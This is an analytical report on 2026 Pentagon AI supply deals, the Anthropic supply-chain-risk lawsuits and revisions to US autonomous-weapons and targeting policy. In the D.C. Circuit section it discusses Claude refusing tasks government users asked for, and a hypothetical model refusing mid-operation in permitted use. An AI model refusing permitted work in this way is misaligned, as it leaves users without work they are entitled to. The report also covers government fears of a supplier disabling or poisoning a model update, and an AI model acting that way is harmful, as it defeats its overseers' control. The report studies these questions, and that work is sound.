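As written, this covers the purchased data that the Pentagon had reportedly insisted on analysing in its last offer to Anthropic a few days earlier. The Pentagon may have changed its mind under public pressure, or it may have thought that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" would still allow the analysis. If analysts search a purchased database for foreign agents and the model also processes a million Americans' records, the Pentagon could say that it was not deliberately monitoring any of those Americans. Warren asked Hegseth whether the contracts allow such "incidental,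 non-targeted surveillance".

The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services under the deal. OpenAI wrote that serving them would take "a new agreement". Altman, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), said it would take "a follow-on modification" to the contract, which sounds like a smaller step. Either would require OpenAI's consent. The exclusion does not obviously cover intelligence staff in the combatant commands, who work on targets and are not part of a separate agency.

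OpenAI did not announce any change to the weapons clause on 2 March. It had shown that it could get stricter wording from the Pentagon within a few days, but it used this opportunity only to tighten the wording on surveillance.

### Criticism of the secrecy

In March, The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI had released only "snippets" of the contract and had not responded to requests for specific language. The later lawsuit produced more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, on four suppliers. In September, TechRadar noted that OpenAI had still not published the complete contract.

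Some secrecy is reasonable, since a contract for classified work may describe missions, networks or prices. Keeping the limits on use secret is harder to justify, because OpenAI published some of them and an enemy would learn little from the rest. Publishing only some clauses also makes them hard to interpret. A definition of "human control" elsewhere in the contract could make the weapons clause much stronger, and a clause prioritizing "operational requirements" could weaken it.

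The released papers have also led to some overstatement. All four prototype contracts from July 2025, including Anthropic's, mention refining models for "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, told The Intercept that this casts doubt on the companies' stated limits. But "autonomous systems" can include unarmed drones and office software, so the phrase alone does not show that anyone agreed to build autonomous weapons.

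Khlaaf's other objection, that companies should not judge the risks of their own products, is stronger. She would prefer independent assessments. Under the contracts, the companies forecast the risks of their own future models. They also work closely with the Pentagon, receiving briefings on military missions, advising on its AI strategy and joining it in simulated exercises. A supplier this involved is likely to know more about how the military uses its models than a seller of ordinary software would, but it also has more to lose by objecting.

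### Google and xAI

xAI agreed to put its Grok models on classified systems in February, before OpenAI's deal. Google followed in late April by amending its existing contract. All three companies accepted "any lawful purpose", according to Fortune (2026).

Google's terms seem to give the Pentagon more freedom than OpenAI's do. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. If so, Google cannot rely on its filters to enforce a limit that the Pentagon opposes. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* adds that the agreement, as The Information described it, lacked Anthropic's ethical restrictions. A Google spokesperson said the company still supported a consensus against using AI for autonomous weapons "without appropriate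 human oversight", a phrase about as flexible as the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment".

Hours before news of the agreement broke, more than 560 Google employees published an open letter opposing such a deal. They argued that harmful uses could happen without their knowledge because the work was classified, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). Google itself could also be unaware of such uses. Several employees had resigned in the 2018 revolt over Project Maven, but this time management did not give way. The Pentagon also had other suppliers by then, so a refusal would probably have harmed Google more than the military.

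In February, Google left a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. That decision is consistent with supplying Gemini to the Pentagon if Google objects to building weapons but not to providing a general-purpose model. However, the known terms would not stop the Pentagon from connecting Gemini to a swarm that another company had built.

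### The agreements of 1 May

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for what it called "lawful operational use" on its secret and more highly classified networks, known as Impact Levels 6 and 7. *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026) lists seven companies: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Oracle became the eighth. OpenAI said the announcement referred to its existing agreement. A Pentagon official told the Los Angeles Times that some of the other companies did not yet have formal contracts.

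One supplier obtained wording that there should be human oversight of missions in which the AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, according to a person familiar with the agreement. The person spoke to a news agency, whose report Newsmax published as *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026). The agreement also required uses to be consistent with constitutional rights and civil liberties. The supplier may be Nvidia, because a source described the civil-liberties wording in Nvidia's agreement to the Los Angeles Times in almost the same terms, but neither report confirms this.

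If the description is accurate, that clause is better than OpenAI's in one respect, because it does not depend on what Pentagon policy requires. It is still weaker than Anthropic's limit, because oversight could mean an operator who watches a screen while the weapon chooses its own targets.

The known terms compare as follows:

| Supplier | Permitted purpose | Weapons wording | Supplier's safeguards | What is public |
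|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | Cloud only; OpenAI controls its safety systems; cleared staff | Selected clauses and redacted contract papers |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | Unknown | Google reportedly adjusts safety settings on request | Press reports; redacted papers from the prototype contract |
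| xAI (SpaceX) | Any lawful purpose | Unknown | Unknown | Press reports; redacted papers from the prototype contract |
| Nvidia | Lawful operational use | Unknown, unless it is the supplier with the human-oversight clause | Unknown | One source's description |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Lawful operational use | Unknown | Unknown | The announcement; unclear whether it changed their older terms |
| Oracle | Lawful operational use | Unknown | Unknown | The announcement |
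| Reflection | Lawful operational use | Unknown | Unknown | The announcement; it had released no model by July |

The suppliers also provide different things, so the same wording would not give them all the same control. Amazon can host other companies' models, and a host may be able to see activity that the model's developer can't. Nvidia and Reflection specialise in open models, which outsiders can copy and build on. A customer with a copy of such a model can retrain it to refuse less, or run it on a drone if the hardware is powerful enough, so OpenAI's cloud-only argument would not apply to these models.

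Michael told CNBC on the day of the announcement that guardrails were "negotiable" and that companies had "different views" on them. This is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's refusal in February to accept Anthropic's two limits. The Pentagon may accept limits that restate its own policies but reject those that would still apply if those policies changed. The unnamed supplier's human-oversight clause, if it is binding, does not fit that explanation very well.

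In her letter, Warren asked Hegseth for the full terms of all eight agreements. She asked whether they were identical and whether the Pentagon had offered any company narrower language than it had offered Anthropic. She set a deadline of 20 July. She also asked how the Pentagon decides what level of human judgment is "appropriate", since most of the known contract language leaves that decision to the Pentagon.

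The Pentagon has been moving its classified AI work to the new suppliers. Vincent (2026) reported on 11 September that officials had fast-tracked the migration and begun deploying frontier models tuned for military use (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

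## The court rulings on the Anthropic designation

Nobody disputes that the Pentagon may switch from Claude to other suppliers. Anthropic sued because the Pentagon also declared it a national-security risk, which shut it out of other companies' defence contracts. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal trial court in San Francisco struck down one such designation, together with President Trump's government-wide ban. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. That designation remains in force, so the Pentagon can still keep Anthropic out of its contracts.

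### Two statutes and two courts

Defense Secretary Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes at once, and challenges to them go to different courts.

Congress passed what is now section 3252 of title 10 in 2010 because it feared that a globalised IT industry had left military networks open to attack. The section lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or to command forces. It applies only to the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage such a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" it to spy on it or degrade it. Anthropic challenged its designation under this section in San Francisco, using both the general law on agency decisions and constitutional claims.

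Section 4713 of title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition of supply chain risk, quoted in National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" its design, integrity or operation. A company that receives a notice under the act has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, and no trial court hears the case first.

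| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest verb in the definition | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Court | Federal trial court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Anthropic's request | Cancel the designation and forbid the government to enforce it | Suspend the designation, then cancel it |
| Interim order | 26 March: blocked | 8 April: left in force |
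| Decision | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful |

The San Francisco case was also broader, covering Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to review only the section 4713 notice.

### The interim orders of March and April

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It blocked the section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop the department from lawfully changing suppliers. The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

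On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the section 4713 designation but sped up the case. The court compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict", as quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. At the hearing on 19 May, Judge Karen Henderson called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*).

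A defence contractor that had heard only about the California injunction might have thought it could use Claude in Pentagon work again, but the section 4713 designation was still in effect.

### Why Lin found retaliation

Under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government did not contest the deterrent effect but argued that a contract negotiation was not protected speech. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California replied that Anthropic had been publicly discussing the proper limits on the government's use of AI, a matter of public concern.

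Her main evidence of motive was the Pentagon's own documents. A four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated 2 March, contained the only analysis behind the designation. Michael wrote that the risk increased when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and increased further when the company began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his post.

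The timing supported the same conclusion. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a security clearance and recorded no supply-chain concern. Officials raised the idea of a designation only after the dispute became public, and they acted the day after Amodei published his refusal.

The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly, but Lin found that it had not proved this. She relied partly on the government's argument in court that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said. If that were true, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed the risk.

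This is the most contestable part of her reasoning. Hegseth's private threat of 24 February depended on whether the company accepted "all lawful uses", which suggests that a quiet refusal might have led to at least some of the same measures. But a refusal doesn't explain all of them. Trump's order also covered agencies with no national security role, and Hegseth's order covered private business unrelated to the military. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company.

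### The missing evidence of sabotage

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He repeated this in a declaration to the court on 17 March. A week later, after Anthropic had explained that it could not reach a model on the Pentagon's networks, he submitted another declaration that discussed only the risk from future versions. By the summer the government was arguing that Anthropic might "poison" an update.

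Lin found no "articulable basis" for expecting this. The Pentagon tests each new version before installing it, using prompts that imitate real uses. The government did not claim that its audit had found malicious changes, or offer evidence that the tests would miss them. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. That left only the government's distrust of Anthropic, which it based on the company's public statements and its questions about how the military used Claude.

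Officials' behaviour also made the fear hard to believe. Michael had kept negotiating after the designation. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its newer model, and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it, according to news reports.

Lin therefore held that section 3252 did not apply. She read it as aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". The Pentagon had also skipped safeguards that Congress and its own regulations required:

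- The letters to congressional committees had to discuss less intrusive measures and explain why they wouldn't work. Hegseth's six identical letters did not.
- The under secretary for intelligence had to assess the risk. Michael did so instead, while he was negotiating with the company he was assessing.

These rules matter because an obvious less intrusive measure was available. The Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude, with the help Amodei had offered.

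Lin cancelled the designation and barred the government from enforcing it, but she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers. She also did not hold some agencies liable on particular claims because they had done nothing or taken only interim steps. MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier by lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit on restrictions in the model

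Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" in section 4713 as to "arrange, operate, or control". He held that the word does not require a bad motive, so he did not need to find that Anthropic might commit sabotage. The statute "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", a passage that Anthropic's later petition quotes, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, training Claude to refuse certain tasks manipulates its design and operation, so the risk from those refusals falls within the definition.

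Katsas then found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that the risk was real. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* describes evidence that restrictions in Claude had stopped it from doing things government users asked for, and that there had been a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation. Katsas wrote that because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage".

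This worry is more plausible than the one about sabotage. Suppose an air-defence unit uses a model to sort radar tracks, and an officer approves each shot. If the prompts resemble a request to choose targets without supervision, the model might refuse in the middle of an attack, even though the use is permitted and nobody at Anthropic has intervened. Anthropic's lack of access to the network, which helped its case in California, would also prevent it from correcting the fault. Realistic tests should find most of these refusals, but they can't include every prompt that might arise in a war.

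The evidence that this risk was unusually high at Anthropic is weaker. Lin's order describes refusals only at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and those involved the commercial version of Claude. Lin saw no sign that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem. She also found it undisputed that, before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

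The judges also seem to disagree about how Anthropic can enforce its limits on Pentagon work. Lin treated the limits as purely contractual, whereas Katsas thought Anthropic could enforce them through training. Both may be right at different stages, since Anthropic cannot control a model after delivery but could train a restriction into the next version.

### Henderson's dissent

Henderson thought the majority had applied the statute far beyond its purpose. She argued that Congress passed it to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to target an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's decision, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

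The wording of the statutes gives the majority a good answer to part of this. Section 4713 refers to "any person", while the older section 3252 refers to "an adversary", so Congress evidently knew how to write the narrower rule.

Its answer on "manipulate" is weaker. Every developer arranges and controls how its software works, and every supplier that trains a model to refuse some requests would meet the majority's definition. OpenAI, which won't supply a model without safety training, would meet it as easily as Anthropic. The Secretary must still find that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. These findings are now the main protection for a domestic supplier, but the D.C. Circuit treated balancing the risks from new technology as the Secretary's job.

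### Where the rulings conflict

The two rulings are compatible as readings of the statutes. A supplier that openly restricts its product may be "any person" who "manipulates" it under one statute without being "an adversary" who "subverts" a system under the other. According to the National Law Review, Katsas himself distinguished section 3252 as the narrower law.

The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile, because the First Amendment applies the same way whichever statute the Pentagon cites. Lin found that Hegseth acted largely because of what Anthropic said in public, but the D.C. Circuit found that he excluded the company because it refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. The panel had leaned this way since April, when it called the refusal the "impetus" for the designation, in a statement reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay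 Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

The courts differed partly because they were reviewing different actions. Lin considered the designation together with two angry social media posts and a government-wide ban, which make retaliation easier to see. The D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion from Pentagon procurement, which looks more like an ordinary dispute with a supplier. But Lin also found retaliation in the memo behind the section 3252 designation, which Hegseth signed on the same day as the other designation. It is hard to believe that he made one decision mainly to punish speech and the other for an unrelated reason.

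The courts also disagree about notice. Lin held that the Pentagon should have told Anthropic its reasons and let it reply before acting, since nothing made the matter urgent. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier in favour of Hesai Technology, which the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". In Anthropic's case, the D.C. Circuit accepted prompt notice of the exclusion and a chance to contest it afterwards. Hegseth had made a formal finding of urgency under section 4713, which may explain some of the difference.

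The majority added that any procedural failures were harmless because hearing from Anthropic first would not have changed Hegseth's mind. That may be true, but it is an awkward reason to excuse a missing hearing, because an official's failure to listen would then matter less the more determined the official was to act. Lin refused to make the same assumption about the section 3252 designation. She thought Anthropic could easily have corrected the memo's mistake about its access to deployed models.

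### What a supplier can safely say

Neither ruling entitles a supplier to a Pentagon contract on its own terms. A company that states a limit before signing has always risked losing the sale. Since the D.C. Circuit's decision, it also risks being excluded from other companies' Pentagon work if the Secretary thinks the limit might affect how the product behaves.

The decision therefore gives suppliers a reason to put limits in contracts rather than in the model. A supplier could deliver a version without the relevant refusals, show the Pentagon the test results, and argue that Katsas's reasoning does not apply because nothing in the product will "fail to engage". The limit would then be weaker, because it would rest on a contract clause whose breaches the supplier could rarely see. The Pentagon might still not be satisfied, since the supplier could train the restriction into a later version.

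A limit that the Pentagon has already signed is somewhat safer, but Anthropic's limits were also in force when the Pentagon demanded their removal. Asking questions after signing is risky too, because the government used the Anthropic employee's question about the Maduro raid against the company in court. A supplier would be wise to agree in advance on who may ask about a mission, whom they should ask, and what happens to its model until they get an answer.

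The D.C. Circuit did not say that the Pentagon may punish a supplier for its views, so public criticism remains protected in principle. But a company that criticises the Pentagon while refusing its terms will struggle to prove which of the two led to its exclusion. Refusing quietly would avoid provoking officials, but it would also leave the company with less speech on which to base a retaliation claim.

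### The position in November 2026

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, before either the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". It also argues that Hegseth bypassed the statute's notice rules, that the due process ruling conflicts with the court's precedents, and that the majority ignored direct evidence of retaliation. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request a week later.

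On 18 November, the government opposed rehearing by the full court, arguing that the case raises no legal questions broad enough to justify it (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is hard to reconcile with the majority's reading of "manipulate", which could apply to any company that sells the Pentagon a model with trained refusals. The Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

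For now the Pentagon may keep Claude off its own systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work. The government cannot enforce the section 3252 designation, Trump's order or Hegseth's wider ban, so other agencies may buy Claude and defence contractors may use it for their other customers. The Justice Department had already told Lin that the section 3252 designation would not stop contractors from using Claude outside Pentagon work. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, it would not even have stopped them from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. Those assurances did not cover section 4713, under which the Pentagon has told contractors not to use Anthropic's products in Pentagon work.

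The financial effect is uncertain. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures, including the wider bans, would cut its revenue from defence-related clients by 50 to 100% and cost it several billion dollars in 2026. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic says the designation has already cost it billions in lost business.

Neither court decided whether Anthropic's limits were wise, and neither Lin nor Katsas ruled on whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets. The judges also did not have to decide how much human control the law requires over autonomous weapons, or whether the Pentagon may lawfully analyse purchased data on Americans in bulk, so neither opinion sets a precedent on those questions.

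Congress could settle the narrower question of whether refusing contract terms can make a supplier a security risk. In July, a draft of next year's defence bill would have forbidden the Pentagon to designate a domestic company for such a refusal, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). The rule would help Anthropic only if it covered section 4713, the basis for the designation that still stands. Lin has already cancelled the one made under section 3252.

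## Changes to US targeting doctrine and weapons policy, April to December 2026

While the courts considered whether the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic, the military was rewriting its guidance on AI and targets. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures the armed forces use to decide what to attack. The document is unclassified, but the public can read only the 2018 edition. Bloomberg News reviewed the new text and described it in a June report carried by the Indian broadcaster NDTV.

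### AI that starts an action while people monitor it

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning a human initiates actions. It predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

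The main difference between starting an action and monitoring it is that a monitored action goes ahead if the person does nothing. Suppose software proposes 60 strikes an hour, 5% of them are wrong, and an officer needs three minutes to check each one properly. The officer can check 20 an hour. The other 40 wait if a human has to start every strike, but if the AI starts them and the officer monitors, they go ahead unchecked, and on average two of them are wrong. Monitoring also has a military benefit, because the other 38 are valid targets that might otherwise escape. The comparison assumes that the officer refuses to approve any strike without a proper check, but the officers who described Lavender did approve strikes that way.

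The doctrine also warns that commanders must avoid "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and an appendix on earlier attempts describes automation as no replacement for human thinking. The new chapter acknowledges that AI raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but the doctrine provides none. It makes commanders responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area, whatever tools they use, but this doesn't settle whether anyone has to look at a target before a strike.

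The Joint Staff said that the changes came from a multi-year process and that the new edition pays more attention to reducing civilian harm. It is unclear whether the edition reflects lessons from Iran. Targeting experts have suggested having software compare each target with public sites such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. This check might have flagged the school in Minab.

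### Whether a human is "always in the loop"

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets".

The official's statement is compatible with the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the chapter describes a possible future. They could still conflict later, depending on which decisions count as "critical", a term the official did not define. If AI only initiated lesser steps, such as sending a drone to take another picture, a person could still order every strike. But "completely autonomous systems" are hard to fit into that reading. If the Pentagon adopted such systems for attacks, it could keep its promise only by deciding that some attacks were not critical decisions.

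The second half of the statement is doubtful even today, because the Phalanx gun selects and fires at incoming missiles by itself. The statement is accurate only if the Pentagon doesn't regard the gun's software as an AI technology. The first half describes military practice rather than a published rule, since Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop.

The doctrine does not override the directive. A system in which AI started attacks and an operator could stop them would be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and it would need senior review unless it qualified for an exemption. The exemptions mostly cover defence, so the Pentagon would have to get approval under the directive for any offensive system of this kind, or change the directive. President Trump had already ordered a revision.

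### The presidential memorandum of 5 June

Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which the White House released on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year after that, instead of on the usual ten-year cycle. The memorandum has four "pillars": adopting AI quickly, adapting commercial models, making sure they work and stay available, and holding commanders accountable.

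The memorandum says little about human oversight. Trump criticises competitors for using AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but the phrase "human judgment" never appears. The closest requirement is that AI be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed".

Corrective action can come after a mistake. If the hypothetical radar-hunting munition destroys a weather station, and staff notice the error and reprogram the remaining munitions, the system is arguably controllable, even though nobody could have stopped the first attack. The directive's clause on human judgment goes further by requiring designers to allow for judgment over the use of force itself. The memorandum doesn't require the Pentagon to delete that clause, and a revised directive could contain both requirements.

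The memorandum's civil-liberties limits mostly restate existing law. Agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". If current law lets the Pentagon analyse location data bought from brokers, as Dario Amodei says, the surveillance limit would not prevent it. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the memorandum's drafters of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

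The memorandum also rescinded the Biden administration's rules immediately, although their replacement was not due for 90 days. In the meantime, agencies could keep following their own internal policies, but the government-wide rules on matters such as estimating civilian casualties no longer applied.

Trump was more specific about suppliers. Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, interprets this as an order to drop companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

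That is broader than the text, because a company can limit use by contract without being able to switch the software off. The text is more likely to cover safeguards that act on the model. OpenAI says it has full discretion over the filters around its models on classified networks, and a filter that blocks a request could count as a way to "prevent use".

### The missed deadline for Directive 3000.09

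The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. At the end of that month, the Pentagon had not published a revised directive and officials were still working on it, according to a Washington Post report relayed by *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. No revision of the 2023 directive seems to have appeared by early December either.

An unpublished new version of the directive could exist, since the Pentagon didn't make the April doctrine public for two months. Congress should know if there is one, because the law requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. Until a new text appears, the public has to assume that the 2023 rules, including senior review, still apply.

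### Proposals for the revision

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum to warn against a rushed revision. He argued, mainly on military grounds, that American forces depend on bases in other countries and on permission to fly over them, and that an ally might withdraw that permission if an autonomous weapon killed its civilians or soldiers. In his view, an adversary could provoke such an incident by deceiving a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too hastily.

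This is a useful reply to the claim that testing only slows the military down, because losing an air base over a weapon would cancel out any time saved by testing it less. Gallego asked whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on or crossing their territory, and whether the group that develops them had its own civilian-harm staff. He also asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by decision-support software's recommendations. The existing directive mostly excludes such software, so the new one would need a wider scope to address this properly.

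Noah Tan, writing for Just Security in July, argues that the Pentagon's definitions of autonomous weapons should be updated rather than overhauled, because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and this makes any rule about them hard to apply. His example of a drone swarm sent against a tank formation shows how much can depend on a definition. If the scouts' report is 20 minutes old and the tanks travel at 30 kilometres an hour, they could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where the scouts saw them, an area of about 314 square kilometres. This is slightly larger than the radar-hunting munition's search area.

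The Pentagon would treat the munition as autonomous, but might treat the swarm as semi-autonomous because a commander selected a "specific target group". A tighter definition could require the commander to select the group again once the sighting reaches a set age or the group scatters beyond a set distance. This short change would determine whether the swarm needed senior review, but it would not help with software that recommends targets to a person.

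In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it does, but that people still picture a drone or missile. In their view, the software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and decides when to strike is what selects the target. They would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that selects and engages targets without further human intervention, "whether embodied in a munition or running as the software that commands one".

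This would change less than it appears to, because the directive almost certainly already covers software that sends its targets straight to a launcher, and Maven would stay outside it as long as a person approved each target. Bondar and Mande also write that the directive would cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", a much wider category that would include Maven and perhaps the program that schedules fuel deliveries. The Pentagon would have to choose between the narrower and wider scopes.

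Even under the narrower version, reviewers would have to examine the software as well as the drones it commands. The directive requires a new review when a weapon's algorithms change substantially, but Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release. If a new model counted as a substantial change, senior officials might have to review the same system several times a year, or the Pentagon would have to delay the updates.

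Bondar and Mande would not want the delay. They favour experimenting with autonomy in American exercises now, because Russia is learning from systems it uses in Ukraine. But they describe Russia's lead inconsistently, writing first that nobody has yet fielded a drone with full autonomy from start to finish, and later that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". If the first statement is right, the Pentagon has more time for reviews than the second suggests.

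### Human oversight in the defence bills

Congress could put the rules into law, which would stop the Pentagon from rewriting them by itself. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill for 2027, which includes provisions on autonomous weapons and military AI. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, these provisions largely follow a bill that the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed had introduced two days earlier. The committee's Republican majority accepted them.

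The draft differs from the directive in several ways:

| Subject | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Senate committee draft (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Weapons must allow "appropriate levels" | Personnel must exercise "appropriate levels" and commanders keep "ultimate human responsibility" |
| Stopping an attack | A weapon that can't keep to its limits must break off or ask an operator | Systems must allow supervision, intervention or termination, and manual control |
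| Records | AI must be traceable, so that staff can audit it | Systems must keep records of target selection data and logic |
| Failures | Tests must show that failures will be rare and limited | The Pentagon must also collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
| Nuclear weapons | Separate policy keeps a human in the loop | No use of AI or autonomy for a decision to launch or detonate |

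The draft's rule on stopping an attack could be much stricter than current policy. Operators cannot supervise or stop a loitering munition that has lost its radio link, or many missiles after launch. Read literally, the draft would rule out some of the weapons that Michael Horowitz thinks commanders can use with proper judgment. The committee probably did not intend this, because the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The rule may only require that an operator be able to intervene before launch, in which case it would add little to the directive.

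Records of a system's target selection would help investigators learn why it chose a building, but might not show how carefully an officer had checked its recommendation. The collection of near misses might be more useful for finding weak human checks, if it included cases where an operator nearly approved a bad target.

The draft would also write the 2023 review process into law and make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking these systems in realistic conditions. The office may struggle to do so because the administration's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

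Other senators wanted to go further. Unlike the committee draft, Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons. Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin introduced separate proposals. Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam introduced a bill that supplied substantial parts of the committee's text. The committee's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' proposals.

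The House Armed Services Committee approved a shorter version on 5 June, the day of Trump's memorandum. It would direct the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but would leave more of the decisions to officials. If the House wording prevailed, Congress would mostly be ordering a revision the president had already ordered. In the summer, Liang described the Senate provisions' prospects as uncertain, and neither version seems to have become law by early December.

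### Faster approval of counter-drone weapons

Hegseth shortened the approval process for weapons that shoot down or disable drones. Under a memo he signed on 28 September, lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials can grant temporary approvals when tests suggest the risk is low or manageable. The memo does not change the rules on when troops may fire.

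Ten days may well be enough to review a jammer that makes a drone land. A gun that fires over a town is harder to review, because lawyers have to consider where missed shots and debris will fall. The directive already exempts many counter-drone weapons from senior review, so the legal and safety reviews matter more for them than for most autonomous weapons. The ban on repeated reviews is sensible if "the same use" means the same kind of place, but less so if a review done for a desert base also clears the gun for a city.

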